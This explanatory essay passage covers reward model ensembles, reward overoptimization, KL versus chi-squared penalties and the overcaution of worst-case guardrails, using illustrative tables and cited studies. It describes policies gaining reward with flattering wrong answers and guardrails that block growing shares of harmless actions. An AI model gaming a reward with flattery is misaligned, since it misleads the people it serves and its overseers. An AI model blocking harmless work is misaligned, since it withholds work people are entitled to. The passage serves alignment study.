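Developers can use reward models to test whether a system can detect its own errors. They can train several on the same comparisons from different random starting points and treat disagreement between them as a warning. They can then rate each answer by the lowest score it receives, which is the maxmin criterion, or by its average score minus a penalty for disagreement. Both methods resemble the pessimism of offline reinforcement learning.

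The invented scores below show what this can and can't catch.

| Answer | Average of five scores | Lowest of five scores | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Unusual, poorly tested | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Flattering and wrong | 3.0 | 2.9 | −1.0 |

Between the first two answers, choosing by average score selects the unusual one, and choosing by lowest score correctly selects the plain one. But all five reward models learned from people who like flattery, so they give the third answer similar scores, and it wins by either method. Disagreement between the models measures uncertainty about which one is right, so it can't reveal an error they all share.

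Thomas Coste and colleagues measured the benefit in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They used a larger reward model in place of human judges, both to label the training comparisons and to grade the final answers. When they generated many answers and picked the one with the best cautious score from the ensemble, quality improved by up to 70% over a single reward model, and the usual decline from optimising too hard practically disappeared. This held even when they reversed a quarter of the labels at random. However, because the larger model supplied both the labels and the grades, the experiment could not detect errors caused by that model's own biases.

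In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that groups of reward models did better than single ones, especially when the members had differed from the earliest stage of training. But some ways of exploiting the reward models still worked because all the members made similar mistakes. Adding more members trained in the same way would not fix this. Developers would need evidence from a different source, such as experts who check whether the answers are true.

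### Why the entropy penalty isn't doubt

When developers fine-tune a language model, they usually add a relative entropy penalty, and it is easy to mistake this for robust control. Let *π*₀ be the reference policy, meaning the probabilities of each answer before this stage of training, and *r* the reward model's score. The new policy *π* maximises

$$E_\pi[r] - \tau R(\pi\|\pi_0), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}.$$

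The adversary in the multiplier criterion shifts weight towards bad outcomes. Here the sign in the exponent is reversed, so the policy shifts weight towards the answers with the highest scores, including any whose scores are mistakenly high.

Suppose the reference policy gives a correct answer 50% of the time, a useless one 49% of the time and a flattering one 1% of the time. The reward model scores these answers 1, 0 and 3, but their true values are 1, 0 and −1.

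| Penalty *τ* | Share of flattering answers | Average score | True average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (no change) | 1% | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 3% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 49% | 1.92 | −0.04 |

The score keeps rising while the true value rises and then falls. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the same pattern in language models in 2022.

The relative-entropy penalty protects against some errors, since a policy that stays close to the reference can't lose much from overrated answers unless the overrating is large. But it gives the same protection whether a score rests on thousands of comparisons or none. Thomas Kwa and colleagues showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this protection can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose it mistakenly gives an answer a score of 10,000. A policy that gives this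 answer with probability 0.001 raises its average score by 10. Even if the answer had a one-in-a-billion chance under the reference policy, the relative entropy is only 0.013.

In *Correlated Proxies* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan recommend the chi-squared divergence instead, which grows much faster when rare answers become common. In the table, moving from *τ* = 1 to *τ* = 0.5 raises relative entropy about sevenfold, from 0.24 to 1.74, and chi-squared about 25-fold, from 0.96 to 23.5. They show that if the score and the true value have a positive correlation *ρ* under the reference policy, then

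$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{gain in score} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

with each gain measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. Unlike the usual penalty, this bound contains a measure of how far to trust the reward. It also covers errors that a whole group of reward models shares, but someone has to estimate *ρ* from true values.

### Timidity and competition

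All the worst-case designs become more cautious as they cover more possibilities. Suppose each plausible theory wrongly predicts harm from 1% of harmless actions, independently of the others. A guardrail that blocks an action whenever any theory predicts harm then stops about 5% of harmless actions with five theories and 63% with a hundred. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among the open problems in their 2024 paper and suggest a mentor as a possible remedy.

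Blocking an action also prevents designers from collecting the evidence that could show it to be harmless. A supervised or simulated trial can provide that evidence, as long as the trial itself is safe. For actions that can't be tried safely, designers have to accept that some will stay blocked permanently, possibly by mistake.

Early tests with language models suggest that adding caution doesn't reliably improve safety. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) examines guardrails that predict the consequences of an agent's actions before allowing them. Using these predictions to block actions gave useful protection in some settings, but the benefit varied between language models and environments, and relying more heavily on the predictions did not steadily improve safety. The guardrails also required much more computation and could reduce the number of tasks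 the agent completed.

A developer that adds a guardrail on its own may lose customers long before the benefit shows, unless regulators or insurers impose the same caution on its competitors. Suppose a system without a guardrail causes a disaster once in 10,000 tasks. A customer who gives it 100 tasks a month has a 99% chance of seeing no disaster that month, but will notice straight away if a rival product with a guardrail refuses five of the hundred.
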